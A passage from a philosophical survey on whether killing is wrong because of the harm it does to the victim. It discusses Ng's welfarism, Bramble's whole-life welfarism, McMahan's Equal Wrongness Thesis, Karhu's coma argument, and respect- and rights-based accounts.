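In 1990 Ng gave several reasons for thinking that rights derive from welfare. He argued that if we keep asking why people have a right, most of us end up talking about welfare. We also need welfare to settle conflicts between rights, as when a Melbourne radio station had to set a limit to free speech and sacked a broadcaster for racist remarks. The obvious explanation for why animals, but not rocks, have a right not to be kicked is that kicking hurts animals. Respecting rights can also lead to disaster. Ng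 imagines that the Devil offers each person ten extra years of life in return for becoming sterile. If everyone used their freedom of contract to accept, humanity would die out in about a century.

These arguments are inconclusive. The comparison with rocks shows that only beings with welfare have rights, but it doesn't show that rights protect only welfare. A series of "why" questions has to stop somewhere, and "because he is a person" is not obviously a worse place to stop than "because he enjoys it". In the most ambitious argument, the argument from disaster, Ng thinks it is illogical to uphold a right for its own sake and then set it aside when the results are terrible. But a right can be a pro tanto reason that concern for welfare sometimes outweighs. Ng replies only that he finds such pluralism unsustainable and will argue against it elsewhere.

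If Ng is right about rights in general, he is presumably right about the right to life. An Epicurean would then have to argue that the benefits of that right go to the living, as Hermarchus did for the ban on homicide.

### Objections that do not help the hermit

Sadists enjoy other people's suffering, and some philosophers think that this pleasure makes the world no better, or even worse. An impure welfarist can agree. A pure welfarist can follow Irwin Goldstein, who thinks that the pleasure is good for the sadist and that what we find repellent is the sadist's character. Or the pure welfarist can deny that the pleasure benefits the sadist much, since, as Fred Feldman suggests, pleasure in what is ugly, false or bestial may be worth less to the person who feels it.

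If the objection succeeds, it answers Fischer's suggestion that you ought to kill the hermit if you would enjoy it, and it stops the pleasure of Ebert's Roman crowd from counting in favour of feeding a slave to lions. But it removes a reason to kill without supplying a reason not to. Even if malicious pleasure made the world worse, that would only be a reason against *enjoying* the killing, and it would not apply to a stranger who killed the hermit out of boredom.

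The happiness of the wicked raises a similar problem. W. D. Ross compared two worlds with equal amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the other the reverse is true. Almost everyone would agree that the first is much better. Pure welfarists can again reply that we are reacting to people's characters, or they can argue that wicked people never truly flourish, so their happiness is only apparent. The objection seems to me stronger than either reply, but it cannot explain why killing the hermit is wrong, because we can say that his killer does not deserve a peaceful old age only if we already think he did something wrong.

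Another objection to pure welfarism concerns distribution. Suppose John is extremely badly off, Freddy is extremely well off, and we can raise the welfare of only one of them, by the same amount in either case. Most people would choose John, but a pure welfarist who simply adds up welfare has to be indifferent. (If the benefit were a hundred dollars, the pure welfarist could say that John would gain more welfare from it, but here the gains are equal.) Bramble suggests that a pure welfarist might cast doubt on the value of equality by asking whether, if John were blind, it would be good in any way to blind Freddy too.

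Ng attacks the most extreme form of concern for the worst off, the *maximin* principle, which says that we should make the worst-off person as well off as possible. A mother can stay at home with her five children or take the most disadvantaged one to a mountain resort for a slight improvement in health. The children's welfare levels are

$$\text{home: } (900, 900, 900, 900, 8) \qquad \text{resort: } (10, 10, 10, 10, 9).$$

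Under maximin, the mother should go to the resort, which raises one child's welfare by 1 and lowers each of the others' by 890. Ng says no sane mother would do it. The example is convincing against maximin, but not against milder views that give some extra weight to the worst off.

Views about distribution can affect which killings are worse, since they may give more weight to a loss when the victim has had little. But they do not explain what is wrong with a killing when the victim loses nothing by dying. Valuing equality for its own sake could even provide a reason in favour of some killings. If the hermit would have had 160 units of welfare over his life and everyone else gets 100, killing him when he has had 100 would make everyone's lifetime total equal.

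Susan Wolf argues that great works of art are valuable even though hardly any single work leaves its audience better off overall. If the novel you enjoyed had never existed, you would have read another just as good. Bramble replies that a work can be valuable if it makes people better off in just one way, and that each great work offers something that no other does. If Wolf is right, some things have a value that does not depend on what they do for anyone, and a human being might be one of them. Killing the hermit would then destroy something valuable even if he lost nothing by dying, which would give the stranger a reason not to kill him. But this is like the reason not to burn a painting, and most people want a reason that concerns the hermit's own interests.

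### Outcomes that are worse for nobody

The most direct objections to premise 3 concern people who do not exist yet. Any serious climate policy would change who is born later, so doing nothing about climate change makes none of the people born later worse off, provided their lives are worth living. Yet doing nothing seems wrong. If it is wrong because of how future people will fare, then an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off than they would have been, and premise 3 is false.

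Narrow welfarists, who compare outcomes only by what happens to people who exist in both, have a further difficulty. Bramble gives three possible worlds with two people in each:

| World | Adam | Bill | Cassie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | – |
| B | – | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | – | 2 |

Only Bill exists in both A and B, and he is better off in B, so narrow welfarism implies that B is better than A. Likewise, C is better than B because of Cassie, and A is better than C because of Adam. So each world is better than one of the others and worse than the remaining one. A narrow welfarist can accept this and deny that "better than" is transitive, as Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin do, but most people would rather give up narrow welfarism. Premise 3 then loses its main support, since narrow welfarism was the most natural reason to accept it.

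Wide welfarists avoid the circle by ranking the three worlds equally. They can also say that a cooler world is better because the people in it will be better off, whoever they are. Their trouble starts when the numbers differ. If we go by average welfare, then, as Ng points out, ten people at 100 are better than a billion people at 99. If we go by the total, we face what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Ng illustrates it with ten billion people who have a billion units each, and a hundred billion billion who have one unit each and whose lives are barely worth living. The totals are

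$$10^{10} \times 10^{9} = 10^{19} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10^{20} \times 1 = 10^{20},$$

so the second world is better. Ng accepts the total view as an ideal, but thinks that existing people may favour themselves to some extent, much as each of us does in daily life.

Narrow and total welfarists also disagree about human extinction. Suppose a whole generation decides not to have children, although any children would have had good lives. The decision seems terrible, yet the people who make it get what they want, and nobody else ever exists to be made worse off by it. A narrow welfarist therefore cannot say that the decision makes things worse, while a total welfarist can, because it prevents so much happiness.

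These cases support the wide welfarist's claim that the hermit's missing 60 units can matter even if nobody is worse off without them. But they also bring back the problem with McMahan's fallback, because the stranger seems to wrong the hermit, while the final generation does not seem to wrong the people it never creates.

### Whole-life welfarism

Bramble (2014), in *Whole-Life Welfarism*, tries to defend the more natural thought that the hermit's death is bad because it is bad for the hermit. He starts from the version of welfarism on which something is bad only if it makes somebody worse off in some way, and distinguishes two readings of it. *At-a-time* welfarism says that something is bad only if it makes somebody worse off in some way at a particular time, while *whole-life* welfarism says that it is bad only if it makes somebody worse off in some way in their life as a whole.

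For most misfortunes it hardly matters which we choose, but it matters for death, because Bramble thinks there is no time at which death makes us worse off. Against priorists, who think it does so beforehand, he cites David Velleman's observation that we do not say that someone's hard youth went better because their youthful hopes came true later. Against Bradley's subsequentism, which gives the dead a welfare level of zero, Bramble imagines Rip, who has a wonderful childhood and a wonderful adulthood with a very long period of unconsciousness in between. Say that he has 60 conscious years at a level of 10 and 540 unconscious ones. If the unconscious years count as zero, his average is 1, which seems far too low. Bramble infers that unconscious people have no welfare level at all, just as a radio turned all the way down produces no sound rather than a sound of zero volume. The same then goes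 for the dead. (Bradley could reply that Rip's average really is 1, and that it seems higher because we naturally average only the years he was awake.)

Bramble accepts the remaining view, atemporalism, but thinks it needs whole-life welfarism. If something can be bad only by making somebody worse off at some time, a timeless harm is not bad, and the stranger did nothing bad to the hermit. Bramble argues that if injuries are instead bad because of what they do to us at particular times, and death because of what it does to our lives as a whole, it may be impossible to say whether a given injury is worse than a given death, since they are bad for different kinds of reason. Whole-life welfarism judges both by their effect on a person's life as a whole. On this view, a broken leg that makes you worse off for weeks is bad only because, and only if, it makes your life as a whole go worse in some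 way.

This is a good reason for a welfarist to look at whole lives, though it won't persuade a strict Epicurean. It also doesn't show that an atemporalist must be a welfarist, because someone who thinks that violating a right is bad in itself can compare deaths with injuries by their effect on whole lives and then count the violation separately.

Bramble thinks his view also solves a puzzle about adding up small harms. It seems worse for one innocent person to die young than for any number of people to have a short, mild headache. But if each headache is slightly bad, enough of them should be worse than the death. John Broome accepts this, and says we should not trust our intuitions about very large numbers. Bramble denies that each headache is bad. He thinks one more headache makes you worse off while it lasts, but doesn't make your life as a whole worse. The same reasoning would answer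 Ebert's example of the cancelled Rod Stewart concert. One disappointing evening makes no fan's life worse as a whole, so there are no seven million units to weigh against the murder of the tea vendor.

Bramble allows that a large number of headaches can make a life go worse, which raises a difficulty. If a thousand headaches make a life worse and zero do not, some headache in between must make a difference, unless lifetime welfare is too vague to have such a point. If a vast number of people had all reached that point, giving each of them one more headache would make every one of their lives go slightly worse, and the puzzle would arise again.

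Whole-life welfarism may also imply that killing the hermit did not harm him. Bramble argues that the view fits all the leading theories of welfare, but the form of hedonism he finds most plausible counts only the variety of pleasures in a life and how pleasant the first instance of each kind is. Repeating exactly the same pleasure adds nothing, just as making a drab painting larger does not make it more colourful. The hermit was content and would have stayed content for forty more years in the same hut. If those years had brought him no new kinds of pleasure, then on this theory they would not have made his life as a whole any better.

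## Unequal harm and equal wrongness, 1995 to 2019

If variety is what makes a life go well, as Bramble suspects, the hermit loses less by dying than an explorer of the same age. Other theories of welfare may rank the two differently, but on any plausible theory some people lose far more by dying than others. Hardly anyone concludes that it is less wrong to murder the people who lose least. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that killing is wrong because of what the victim loses. McMahan argues in *Killing and Equality* (1995) that the obvious solutions fail.

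### The harm-based account and its exceptions

McMahan sees the attraction of the harm-based account, on which a killing is more wrong the more it harms its victim, other things being equal. Killing seems wrong mainly because the victim ends up dead. The account makes killing an animal less wrong than killing a person, and it also explains why killing some animals is worse than killing others. A dog's life is normally richer than a frog's and more connected over time, so the dog loses more by dying. But the account needs amending, because attempted murder is wrong even if the bullet misses and does the target no harm. We presumably have to count the harm that the killer expected or intended.

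The phrase "other things being equal" covers several factors. It may matter whether the killer did the harm or merely allowed it, and whether the victim was a friend or a stranger. The phrase also covers what McMahan calls *defeaters*, such as the victim's guilt or consent, which weaken or cancel the moral significance of the harm. Suppose a woman shoots a man who is trying to murder her. He may lose forty good years, just as the hermit did, but because of his guilt, his loss counts much less against her than the hermit's loss counts against the hermit's killer. A patient's request can have the same effect in voluntary euthanasia. McMahan thinks that any satisfactory account of suicide, euthanasia, self-defence or war will need defeaters.

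If killing a dog is less wrong because the dog has lower capacities and therefore loses less, then killing a human being whose capacities are no higher than the dog's, because of a severe impairment from birth, seems less wrong too. McMahan believes that no solution will save all our intuitions about this. He thinks that killing many kinds of animal is considerably worse than people suppose, and that some of the limits on killing such human beings, or letting them die, are too strict. His example is the rule that doctors may not kill an anencephalic infant, one born without most of its brain, in order to transplant its organs. He would revise our views about pain only by treating pain in animals as seriously as we already treat it in impaired people. Ebert goes further and argues that the main reason not to kill a normal adult applies equally to atypical human beings and to many animals.

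### Three pairs of victims

A different problem arises among normal adults, because the capacities that distinguish people from animals also vary from one person to the next. McMahan imagines soldiers from Lieutenant Calley's company, which carried out the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, entering a village and shooting people for no good reason. He considers three pairs of victims:

- Bright is more intelligent and imaginative than Dull, capable of deeper relationships, and naturally cheerful where Dull is gloomy. These differences are mostly genetic.
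- Rich has a much better life ahead of him than Poor because he has more money.
- Young is 20. Old is 90 and may have only weeks or months to live.

The first victim in each pair loses more by dying. But most people think the two murders are equally wrong, and the law treats them that way.

It is easy to put numbers on the last pair. Suppose that life is worth 2 units of welfare a year to both men, that Young would have lived for another 60 years, and that Old would have lived for another three months. Their losses are

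$$2 \times 60 = 120 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 \times 0.25 = 0.5.$$

If wrongness is proportional to loss, killing Young is 240 times as wrong as killing Old. And if a broken leg is a loss of 1 unit, killing Old is only half as wrong as breaking someone's leg.

Insisting that death is a terrible harm doesn't help. If each year of life were worth 200 units instead of 2, the losses would be 12,000 for Young and 50 for Old, and killing Young would still be 240 times as wrong. Defeaters explain how someone can do great harm without doing much wrong, so they can't explain why the soldier who shoots Old seems to do great wrong when the harm is small.

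In a 2002 book, McMahan called the common view the Equal Wrongness Thesis. McMahan (2008) restates it in *Challenges to Human Equality* as the claim that the only facts about a person that affect how wrong it is to kill them are those that might make them liable to be killed or deserving of it. The thesis covers only wrongful killings of persons, meaning individuals who are self-conscious and at least minimally rational. It also assumes that the killers' modes of agency are the same, so it allows that an intended killing may be worse than one the killer merely foresaw.

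In *Not All Killings Are Equally Wrong*, Karhu (2019) calls one killing more wrong than another if the objection to it would be harder to outweigh. *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* mentions that more serious wrongs usually also call for more guilt and, other things equal, deserve more blame and can deserve more punishment. But how hard a wrong is to justify might not match how much blame or punishment it deserves. Someone could think that Old's killer deserves the same sentence as Young's, but that a weaker reason would be enough to justify killing Old. Since neither soldier had any justification, our reaction to the two may be mostly about blame and punishment.

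### Attempts to explain the intuition away

A defender of the harm-based account can say that the murders in each pair are not equally wrong, and try to explain why they seem to be. Perhaps we confuse judging the act with judging the killer. McMahan compares two thieves who each set out to steal something worth $1,000. One succeeds, but the other gets something worth only $1. We may condemn them equally because their characters are equally bad, even though the unlucky thief's act was less wrong.

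McMahan replies that the two killings still seem equally wrong to him even after warning himself about this confusion. He also changes the example so that one killer is worse than the other. The soldier who shoots Young enjoys it, while the one who shoots Old hates it and does it only because the others would ridicule him if he refused. If we were confusing acts with agents, we should now think the killing of Old less wrong, because the killer is less vicious and the harm is smaller. McMahan still finds the two acts equally wrong. Readers who don't share this reaction will have less reason to reject the explanation.

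Or perhaps both crimes are so terrible that we overlook the difference between them. In the 1970s, some commentators thought it made no difference to our judgement of the Khmer Rouge whether they had killed 100,000 people or twenty times as many. But this explanation assumes that killing Old is a terrible crime, which the harm-based account denies. On the figures above, Old loses 0.5 units, and the difference between the two losses is 119.5 units, 239 times as much. It is hard to see how killing Old could be terrible enough to make us overlook a difference that large.

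Another argument is that if you could stop only one of the soldiers, you should presumably save Young, which suggests that killing him would be the greater wrong. McMahan agrees that you should save Young, but thinks that the main reason to prevent wrongdoing is to prevent its consequences. Suppose you can either stop a terrorist's bomb from killing fifty people or stop a gas main from exploding by accident, killing fifty others and slightly injuring a few more. It seems reasonable to stop the gas explosion, though it wouldn't involve any wrongdoing. So even if you should save Young, it doesn't follow that killing him is more wrong.

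One could instead claim that the murders are both equally wrong and equally harmful. The theologian Paul Ramsey wrote that "all our days and years are of equal worth", and that death is no more a tragedy at one time than at another. McMahan wonders whether this means that nobody can have a bad day. He adds that even if all days were equally good, having more of them might be better than having fewer.

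A more promising version starts from the belief that all people's lives are equally valuable. But McMahan thinks this belief is about the worth of the person, whereas the badness of a death depends on how good the rest of that person's life would have been. If the badness of death depended on the person's worth, and everyone has positive worth, death could never be good for anyone, even someone with only agony ahead. McMahan's argument seems right, and it means that murders cannot all be equally wrong on a harm-based account. He appeals instead to respect for the victim's worth, in what he calls the two-tiered account.

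### When the size of the loss matters

McMahan thinks the amount of harm can still matter when an act fails to respect its victim. Suppose one soldier causes a villager ten minutes of moderately severe pain, and another causes someone else an hour of agony. Both fail to respect their victims, but the second act is clearly worse. If disrespect and harm combined in the same way when soldiers kill, shooting Young would be worse than shooting Old, because it would involve the same disrespect and more harm. So if the two killings are equally wrong, the harm must add nothing to their wrongness.

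The intuitions are probably not precise enough to show this. Suppose failing to respect a person's life counts for 10,000 units, and we add the victim's loss to this. The killings of Young and Old then score 10,120 and 10,000.5, a difference of about 1 per cent. We might easily overlook such a difference, or think it in poor taste to mention it. McMahan's reply to the suggestion about enormity does not apply to this mixed view, which can admit that killing Old is a very great crime. The view is no longer purely harm-based, but it gives harm a small role.

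McMahan gives a case in which the size of the loss clearly seems relevant. A runaway train will kill hundreds of people unless a bystander diverts it onto one of two side tracks. Young is stuck on one and Old on the other. Most people think the bystander may divert the train, and McMahan thinks it plausible that the bystander should send it towards Old. He suggests that the size of the victim's loss becomes irrelevant only if the act brings about a death, the victim is a person, and the act is wrong all things considered. Diverting the train is not wrong, so the size of the loss still matters. McMahan admits he cannot explain why these conditions should make such a difference. Some liberals would avoid the question by tossing a coin to give Young and Old equal chances.

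If Rich and Poor are on the tracks instead, there is a reason to spare each of them. Rich would lose more by dying, but Poor has had much less out of life so far, so killing Poor would make their lives even more unequal. McMahan thinks this inequality is a reason to spare Poor from the train, though it doesn't make a soldier's murder of Poor worse than the murder of Rich.

By 2008 McMahan regarded several of these points as serious challenges to equal wrongness. It is worse to break someone's leg than their toe, so why should the amount of harm stop mattering when the harm is death? And if the loss matters when we choose whom to save, or whom to kill when killing is permissible, why not also when we compare murders? McMahan says his 2002 book "neither endorsed nor challenged" equal wrongness, but assumed it for the sake of argument.

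McMahan gives an especially hard case in which someone is certain to die within a minute, and killing them now would save another innocent person. Most people do not think this would be as seriously wrong as killing someone with decades left. A defender of the equal wrongness thesis can reply that the killing would not be wrong at all, so the thesis does not apply to it. But McMahan points out that this makes the comparison with permissible killings more pressing, because the defender must then explain why the size of the victim's loss affects whether a killing is permissible but not how wrong a murder is.

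### Killing and unconsciousness

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen raised a related challenge in 2007. As Karhu sets it out, it consists of three claims that cannot all be true:

1. All killings of persons are equally wrong.
2. It is more wrong to make someone unconscious for a longer time than for a shorter time.
3. Depriving someone of a given amount of conscious life is equally wrong whether one does it by killing them or by making them unconscious.

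Suppose one person has fifty years left to live and another has one. The second claim implies that putting them in a coma until death is a greater wrong to the person with fifty years left. By the third claim, the same is true of killing them, which contradicts the first claim, the Equal Wrongness Thesis. Lippert-Rasmussen would give up that thesis.

Karhu agrees with Lippert-Rasmussen's conclusion but not his argument. Someone who is knocked out normally wakes up, unlike someone who is killed, so killing may be worse even if the victim misses the same amount of conscious life. Lippert-Rasmussen suggests restricting the comparison to comas that last until death. But then the second claim must also be about such comas, which makes it somewhat less appealing, because people who think the length of the loss is irrelevant to killing may think the same about making someone unconscious forever.

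Karhu therefore uses two comparisons. He argues that:

- (A) Killing someone is as wrong as knocking them unconscious until their death, if they lose the same amount of conscious life.
- (B) Knocking someone unconscious until their death is as wrong as knocking them unconscious in the middle of their life, if they lose the same amount of conscious life.

Let $K(t)$ be the wrongness of killing someone who has time $t$ left, $D(t)$ the wrongness of knocking someone unconscious for the last stretch $t$ of their life, and $U(t)$ the wrongness of doing it for the same length of time in mid-life. By (A) and (B),

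$$K(1\text{ month}) = D(1\text{ month}) = U(1\text{ month}).$$

The Equal Wrongness Thesis adds that $K(50\text{ years}) = K(1\text{ month})$, so

$$K(50\text{ years}) = U(1\text{ month}).$$

Killing someone with fifty good years ahead would then be no worse than knocking someone out for a month. Karhu rejects the thesis because this is absurd.

He thinks the question matters in practice. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against a law that would have let the state shoot down hijacked passenger planes to stop terrorists from using them as weapons. The court said that human life has the same protection however long it will last. If the Equal Wrongness Thesis is false, it may matter that the passengers would almost certainly have died soon anyway.

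### Is ending a life worse than ending consciousness?

Matthew Hanser and Frances Kamm think that killing someone has a feature that makes it worse than putting them in a permanent coma. Hanser points out that a comatose person continues in an impaired state, whereas a dead person does not continue. Karhu defends (A) by trying to show that neither ending a person's existence nor stopping their bodily functions makes an act worse in itself.

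He starts with theories on which a person survives as long as enough of their psychology continues, or the parts of their brain capable of consciousness do. He then compares two kinds of brain damage. One destroys the cortex and limbic system, leaving the patient in a permanent vegetative state. The other destroys the reticular activating system, a network in the brainstem that consciousness requires. The second patient will never wake, though their memories and character may still be stored in the brain. On these theories, only the first kind of damage ends the person's existence, but inflicting it on a healthy person does not seem any worse than inflicting the other.

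To address those who think that death is the end of bodily functioning, Karhu imagines a woman in a temporary and harmless coma, whom doctors are about to connect to a life-support machine. If someone destroys the parts of her brain responsible for her mental life before the doctors connect her, her heart and lungs will also stop, but if the person waits until afterwards, the machine will keep them going. It is hard to believe that waiting makes the act less wrong.

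The fact that nobody can undo a killing does not seem to explain why killing is worse. Karhu supposes that a drug could revive the victim, but the killer knows that its only owner will never let anyone use it for this. The killing seems just as wrong as it would be without the drug.

In a stranger example from a manuscript version of the paper, a driver rushing to hospital for life-saving treatment can either run over a pedestrian or press a button that divides the pedestrian, like an amoeba, into two people who land safely on either side of the road. The pedestrian cannot be identical with both people, so the division arguably ends the pedestrian's existence, but it is plainly not as bad as running the pedestrian over.

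### Is the last month special?

To defend (B), Karhu imagines two men who will each live for exactly 1,000 months, or about 83 years. Calvin is 500 months old and Dylan is 999 months old. Calvin also has an identical twin, Caleb. One drug knocks a person out immediately for a month, while another has no effect until the last month of the person's life and then knocks them out for that month. Karhu makes two comparisons:

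| Victim | Age in months | Drug | Month lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan | 999 | Immediate | 1,000th |
| Calvin | 500 | Delayed | 1,000th |
| Caleb | 500 | Immediate | 501st |

Drugging Dylan seems as wrong as drugging Calvin, because each loses the last month of his life, and the delay before Calvin loses his should not matter in itself. Drugging Calvin seems as wrong as drugging Caleb, because each loses one of the 500 months he has left. So drugging Dylan, who will never be conscious again, is as wrong as drugging Caleb, who will wake up in a month.

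Kamm would object that Dylan suffers an additional harm. She thinks that losing one's last period of consciousness is bad in itself, apart from the goods it excludes, because it means that everything is over for one. Karhu asks how bad this could be. If it took three happy years to make up for it, the life of a child who died after two happy years would be bad for the child overall, which he cannot believe. He also points out that everyone has to die eventually. If death is bad in itself by an amount $c$, and $P$ and $F$ are the victim's past and future welfare, as before, an early death has the value

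$$(P - c) - (P + F - c) = -F.$$

The additional badness cancels out, because the victim would have suffered it later anyway.

Daniel Cohen and Morgan Luck defended equal wrongness against Lippert-Rasmussen in 2009 by arguing that what matters is the *proportion* of a person's remaining conscious life that an act takes away. They imagine one alien species that lives for two years and another that lives for a thousand. Knocking out a newborn for a year seems much worse if it belongs to the short-lived species. On this principle, drugging Dylan, who loses all the conscious life he has left, is far worse than drugging Caleb, who loses only one five-hundredth of his. Killing always takes all of a person's remaining conscious life, so the principle also supports the claim that all killings are equally wrong.

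Karhu replies with a case in which a one-year-old member of the short-lived species and a 999-year-old member of the other each have a year left. If you knock both out for that year, each loses all the conscious life it has left, so the principle implies that the two acts are equally wrong. But the younger alien loses half of its whole conscious life, while the older one loses a thousandth. Karhu suggests comparing the loss with the whole conscious life the victim would otherwise have had, which makes the month worth the same to Dylan and Caleb.

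That proposal also has odd results if we combine it with (A). Together they imply that killing a 20-year-old who would have died at 40 is as wrong as killing a 40-year-old who would have died at 80, since each loses half a life, though the second loses twice as many years.

### Where a defender can resist

A defender of equal wrongness should probably concentrate on (B). Karhu's case for (A) is strong. Someone who thinks killing is wrong because it is disrespectful can also accept (A), since permanently ending a person's conscious life seems just as disrespectful as killing them. (B) is harder to accept because it treats ending someone's conscious life as no worse than interrupting it.

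The best place to resist the argument is its comparison between Dylan and Calvin. Dylan's drug leaves him with no future, while Calvin's leaves him with more than forty years. If leaving someone with no future is a special kind of wrong, drugging Dylan is worse. But suppose we replace the drugs with poisons, so that Dylan dies at once and Calvin dies in forty years, a month before he would have died anyway. Both poisonings are killings, so the Equal Wrongness Thesis implies that they are equally wrong. Someone who says that poisoning Dylan is worse because it leaves him no future has to limit the thesis to killings that take effect fairly soon.

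Karhu's premises also imply that killing someone with a month to live is *only* as wrong as knocking someone out for a month, which many critics of equal wrongness will dislike. A more moderate critic might think that every murder is extremely wrong but that some are worse than others. This view avoids the absurd result but is inconsistent with (A) and (B) together, so the moderate critic also has to reject one of them.

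### Consequences for welfarism

If the Equal Wrongness Thesis is true, welfarists about wrongness cannot explain how wrong a murder is simply by measuring what the victim loses, but they could still explain it indirectly. A rule-utilitarian might say that the best rule against murder makes no exceptions for old or unhappy victims, because people would abuse the exceptions. McMahan considers a justification of this kind, that it is best to treat people as equals although they are not, and finds it almost unthinkable. Welfarism about value faces less difficulty, because Young's death can be the greater loss to the world even if the two murders are equally wrong.

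The thesis does not refute premise 3 of the hermit argument, that an act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off. One could hold that a killing is wrong only if the victim loses something, but that the size of the loss doesn't affect how wrong it is. Murdering someone with a minute to live would then be as wrong as murdering Young, while killing someone who would lose nothing would be permissible. This view is consistent but very strange. It is more natural to infer that something other than the loss makes killing wrong. Epicureans can accept that too, since they think dying harms nobody more than anyone else.

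Even if the thesis is false, welfarism could be false too. McMahan discusses several alternatives to the thesis. One gives up all constraints on killing and considers only interests and consequences, which a welfarist could accept. Another holds that it is worse to kill people with higher psychological capacities, a view he calls elitist and profoundly counterintuitive. He also considers whether a person's moral worth matters. When he asks students whether to divert a train towards a virtuous person or an unrepentant murderer who has already served his sentence, they all choose the murderer. If the victim's virtue makes a murder worse, some of the wrongness depends on something other than welfare. But if Karhu's argument succeeds, the harm-based account doesn't have to make all murders equally wrong, and the cases of Young and Old are no longer an objection to it.

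Premise (A) also creates a problem for strict Epicureans. Suppose the stranger had instead put the hermit in a coma for the remaining forty years of his life. The hermit would still have existed, so the no-subject argument gives no reason to deny that the coma left him worse off. Epicurus himself might still deny it, because the hermit would have felt nothing. If killing the hermit is as wrong as putting him in the coma, then killing him is wrong even though, on the strict Epicurean view, it does not leave him worse off. In that case, premise 3 is false. A strict Epicurean who wants to keep premise 3 can reject (A) and say that the coma is worse because it harms the hermit. But then a stranger who had decided to do one or the other ought to kill the hermit rather than put him in the coma.

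## Respect, rights and consent as grounds of the wrongness of killing, 2002 to 2016

If the stranger wrongs the hermit without leaving him worse off, it must be possible to wrong people without harming them. Suppose a man lets himself into your house while you are away for the weekend, sleeps in the spare bed, washes the sheets and leaves. He takes nothing, and you never find out. Your life goes exactly as it would have gone, but he had no right to be there, and you are the person entitled to complain.

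A welfarist can reply that you wanted to keep strangers out, and that your life goes worse when someone thwarts your desires, even if you never learn of it. That would save premise 3, the claim that an act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off. But this reply is harder to apply to a case in McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). A prisoner of war faces certain torture followed by death. He refuses to let his comrades kill him painlessly, because he thinks it would be ignoble to escape torture in a way that affirms the enemy's power over him. McMahan thinks the prisoner's will is decisive here.

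Suppose the prisoner has 20 more units of bad than good ahead of him. On the deprivation account, a comrade who kills him anyway benefits him by 20 units. On the strict Epicurean view, the comrade leaves him neither better nor worse off. Either way, if nobody else is affected, premise 3 implies that the comrade did nothing wrong, and most people would disagree.

### Ewin's puzzle

Thirty years earlier, Ewin (1972), in *What Is Wrong with Killing People?*, had asked what could be wrong with killing if dying need not hurt and the dead are not around to suffer the consequences. He thought, as Marquis did later, that the reason killing is wrong must have something to do with the victim, not with friends or relatives.

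Ewin asked a few acquaintances why killing is wrong, and rejected their answers. Killing may show too little respect for persons, but so does spitting in someone's eye. Killing can't be undone, but that makes an act worse only if it was already wrong. The dead are not frustrated, whereas a prisoner is frustrated for years and may go mad, so killing is not like locking someone up.

He then imagines a man in unbearable pain who has made an appointment for his doctor to kill him, in a society where this is legal. Before the appointment, someone who knows nothing about it breaks in and shoots the man for the joy of killing. The consequences are the same, but the intruder has committed murder and the doctor would not have. Ewin infers that the consequences are incidental to whether a killing is wrong. A welfarist could reply, as Ng does in cases about motive, that the intruder is a vicious man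 who happened to do some good. But a plainer difference is that the man had given permission only to the doctor.

Ewin takes his own answer from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century social contract philosopher. Killing is wrong when it is murder, which is a kind of injustice. This doesn't depend on anyone having actually signed a contract. We all benefit because other people refrain from killing, so it is only just that we refrain too. The rule against killing is therefore like the rule that we should keep our promises, which binds us only if people generally accept it, whereas the rule against kicking dogs would hold even if nobody recognised it. This explains why you may kill someone who is trying to kill you, and why societies differ about which other killings they allow. It also explains why murder is worse than breaking a promise, since people need security for their lives before they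 can enjoy anything else society offers.

That last point is awkward if death is neutral, because security for our lives would then be worth having mainly as protection against fear and pain. Hermarchus had the same difficulty. The account also gives little protection to a hermit who belongs to no society. Ewin does think killing for sheer pleasure would be wrong even in a world without agreements, because someone who does it is not fit to become a social being. This criticizes the stranger's character but doesn't identify anything he did to the hermit. Infants and animals cannot take part in the practice. A society may decide to protect them, but if it does not, they seem to have no complaint under this account.

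### Respect for some, interests for the rest

McMahan thinks that killing is wrong for different reasons depending on the victim. If the victim lacks the psychological capacities of a person, as most animals do, the wrongness depends on its time-relative interest in continuing to live, and so on how much it has to lose. If the victim is a person, killing is wrong because it fails to respect the victim's worth, and the size of the loss makes no difference. McMahan uses this two-tiered account to explain the intuition that murdering a man of 90 is as wrong as murdering a man of 20.

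Neither tier is enough on its own. Murdering the old man would be a minor wrong if only interests counted. If only worth counted, killing an old dog would be as bad as killing a young one with the same capacities, but it seems less bad because the old dog has less to lose. Most people also agree with Judith Jarvis Thomson that we may kill one chicken to save five, but they don't think the same about people. McMahan allows that killing one person may become permissible if it saves enough others.

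McMahan bases his account of respect on Warren Quinn's suggestion that people have moral authority over what others do to them. On Quinn's view, perhaps the most important reason not to kill you is that you choose not to be killed, or would choose this if you considered the matter. McMahan raises two problems. First, if killing you is wrong because it goes against your will, then tweaking your nose against your will should be just as wrong. Second, he imagines a "Deluded Pessimist", who is not depressed but wants to die because he mistakenly accepts a philosophical view on which his life has no value. His future would be well worth living. Killing him would not go against his will, but it still seems wrong.

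McMahan concludes that respecting people means respecting both their will and their good. Murder normally goes against both. Euthanasia goes against neither if the patient asks for it and has only misery to come, so he thinks it is compatible with respect. David Velleman, who follows Immanuel Kant, objects that people who die to escape suffering trade themselves for relief, as if the value of a person could be weighed against the person's comfort. McMahan replies that the same reasoning would rule out strong painkillers, because patients who take them give up some of their capacity for rational thought, at least for a few hours, to feel better.

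If death is neutral, half of this account of respect survives. Killing the hermit is not contrary to his good, but it is contrary to his will, and he was alive when the stranger overrode it. The Deluded Pessimist fares worse, since he wants to die and would lose nothing. Animals fare worst of all, because McMahan protects them only by appealing to what they would lose. (An Epicurean who thinks that death is less good than living on, though not bad, might be able to keep some of this protection.)

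### Rights that fit rational beings

McMahan admits that he does not know exactly what gives persons their worth, though he thinks autonomy must be an important part of it. Burri (2015), in *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm*, explains more fully why people have strong rights against interference. She argues that because human persons can make long-term plans and live by their own principles, it is fitting that they have the main say over what happens to their bodies and minds. She quotes Quinn, who wrote that if morality allowed us to kill people whenever this was collectively best, it would picture each of them "as a cell in the collective whole".

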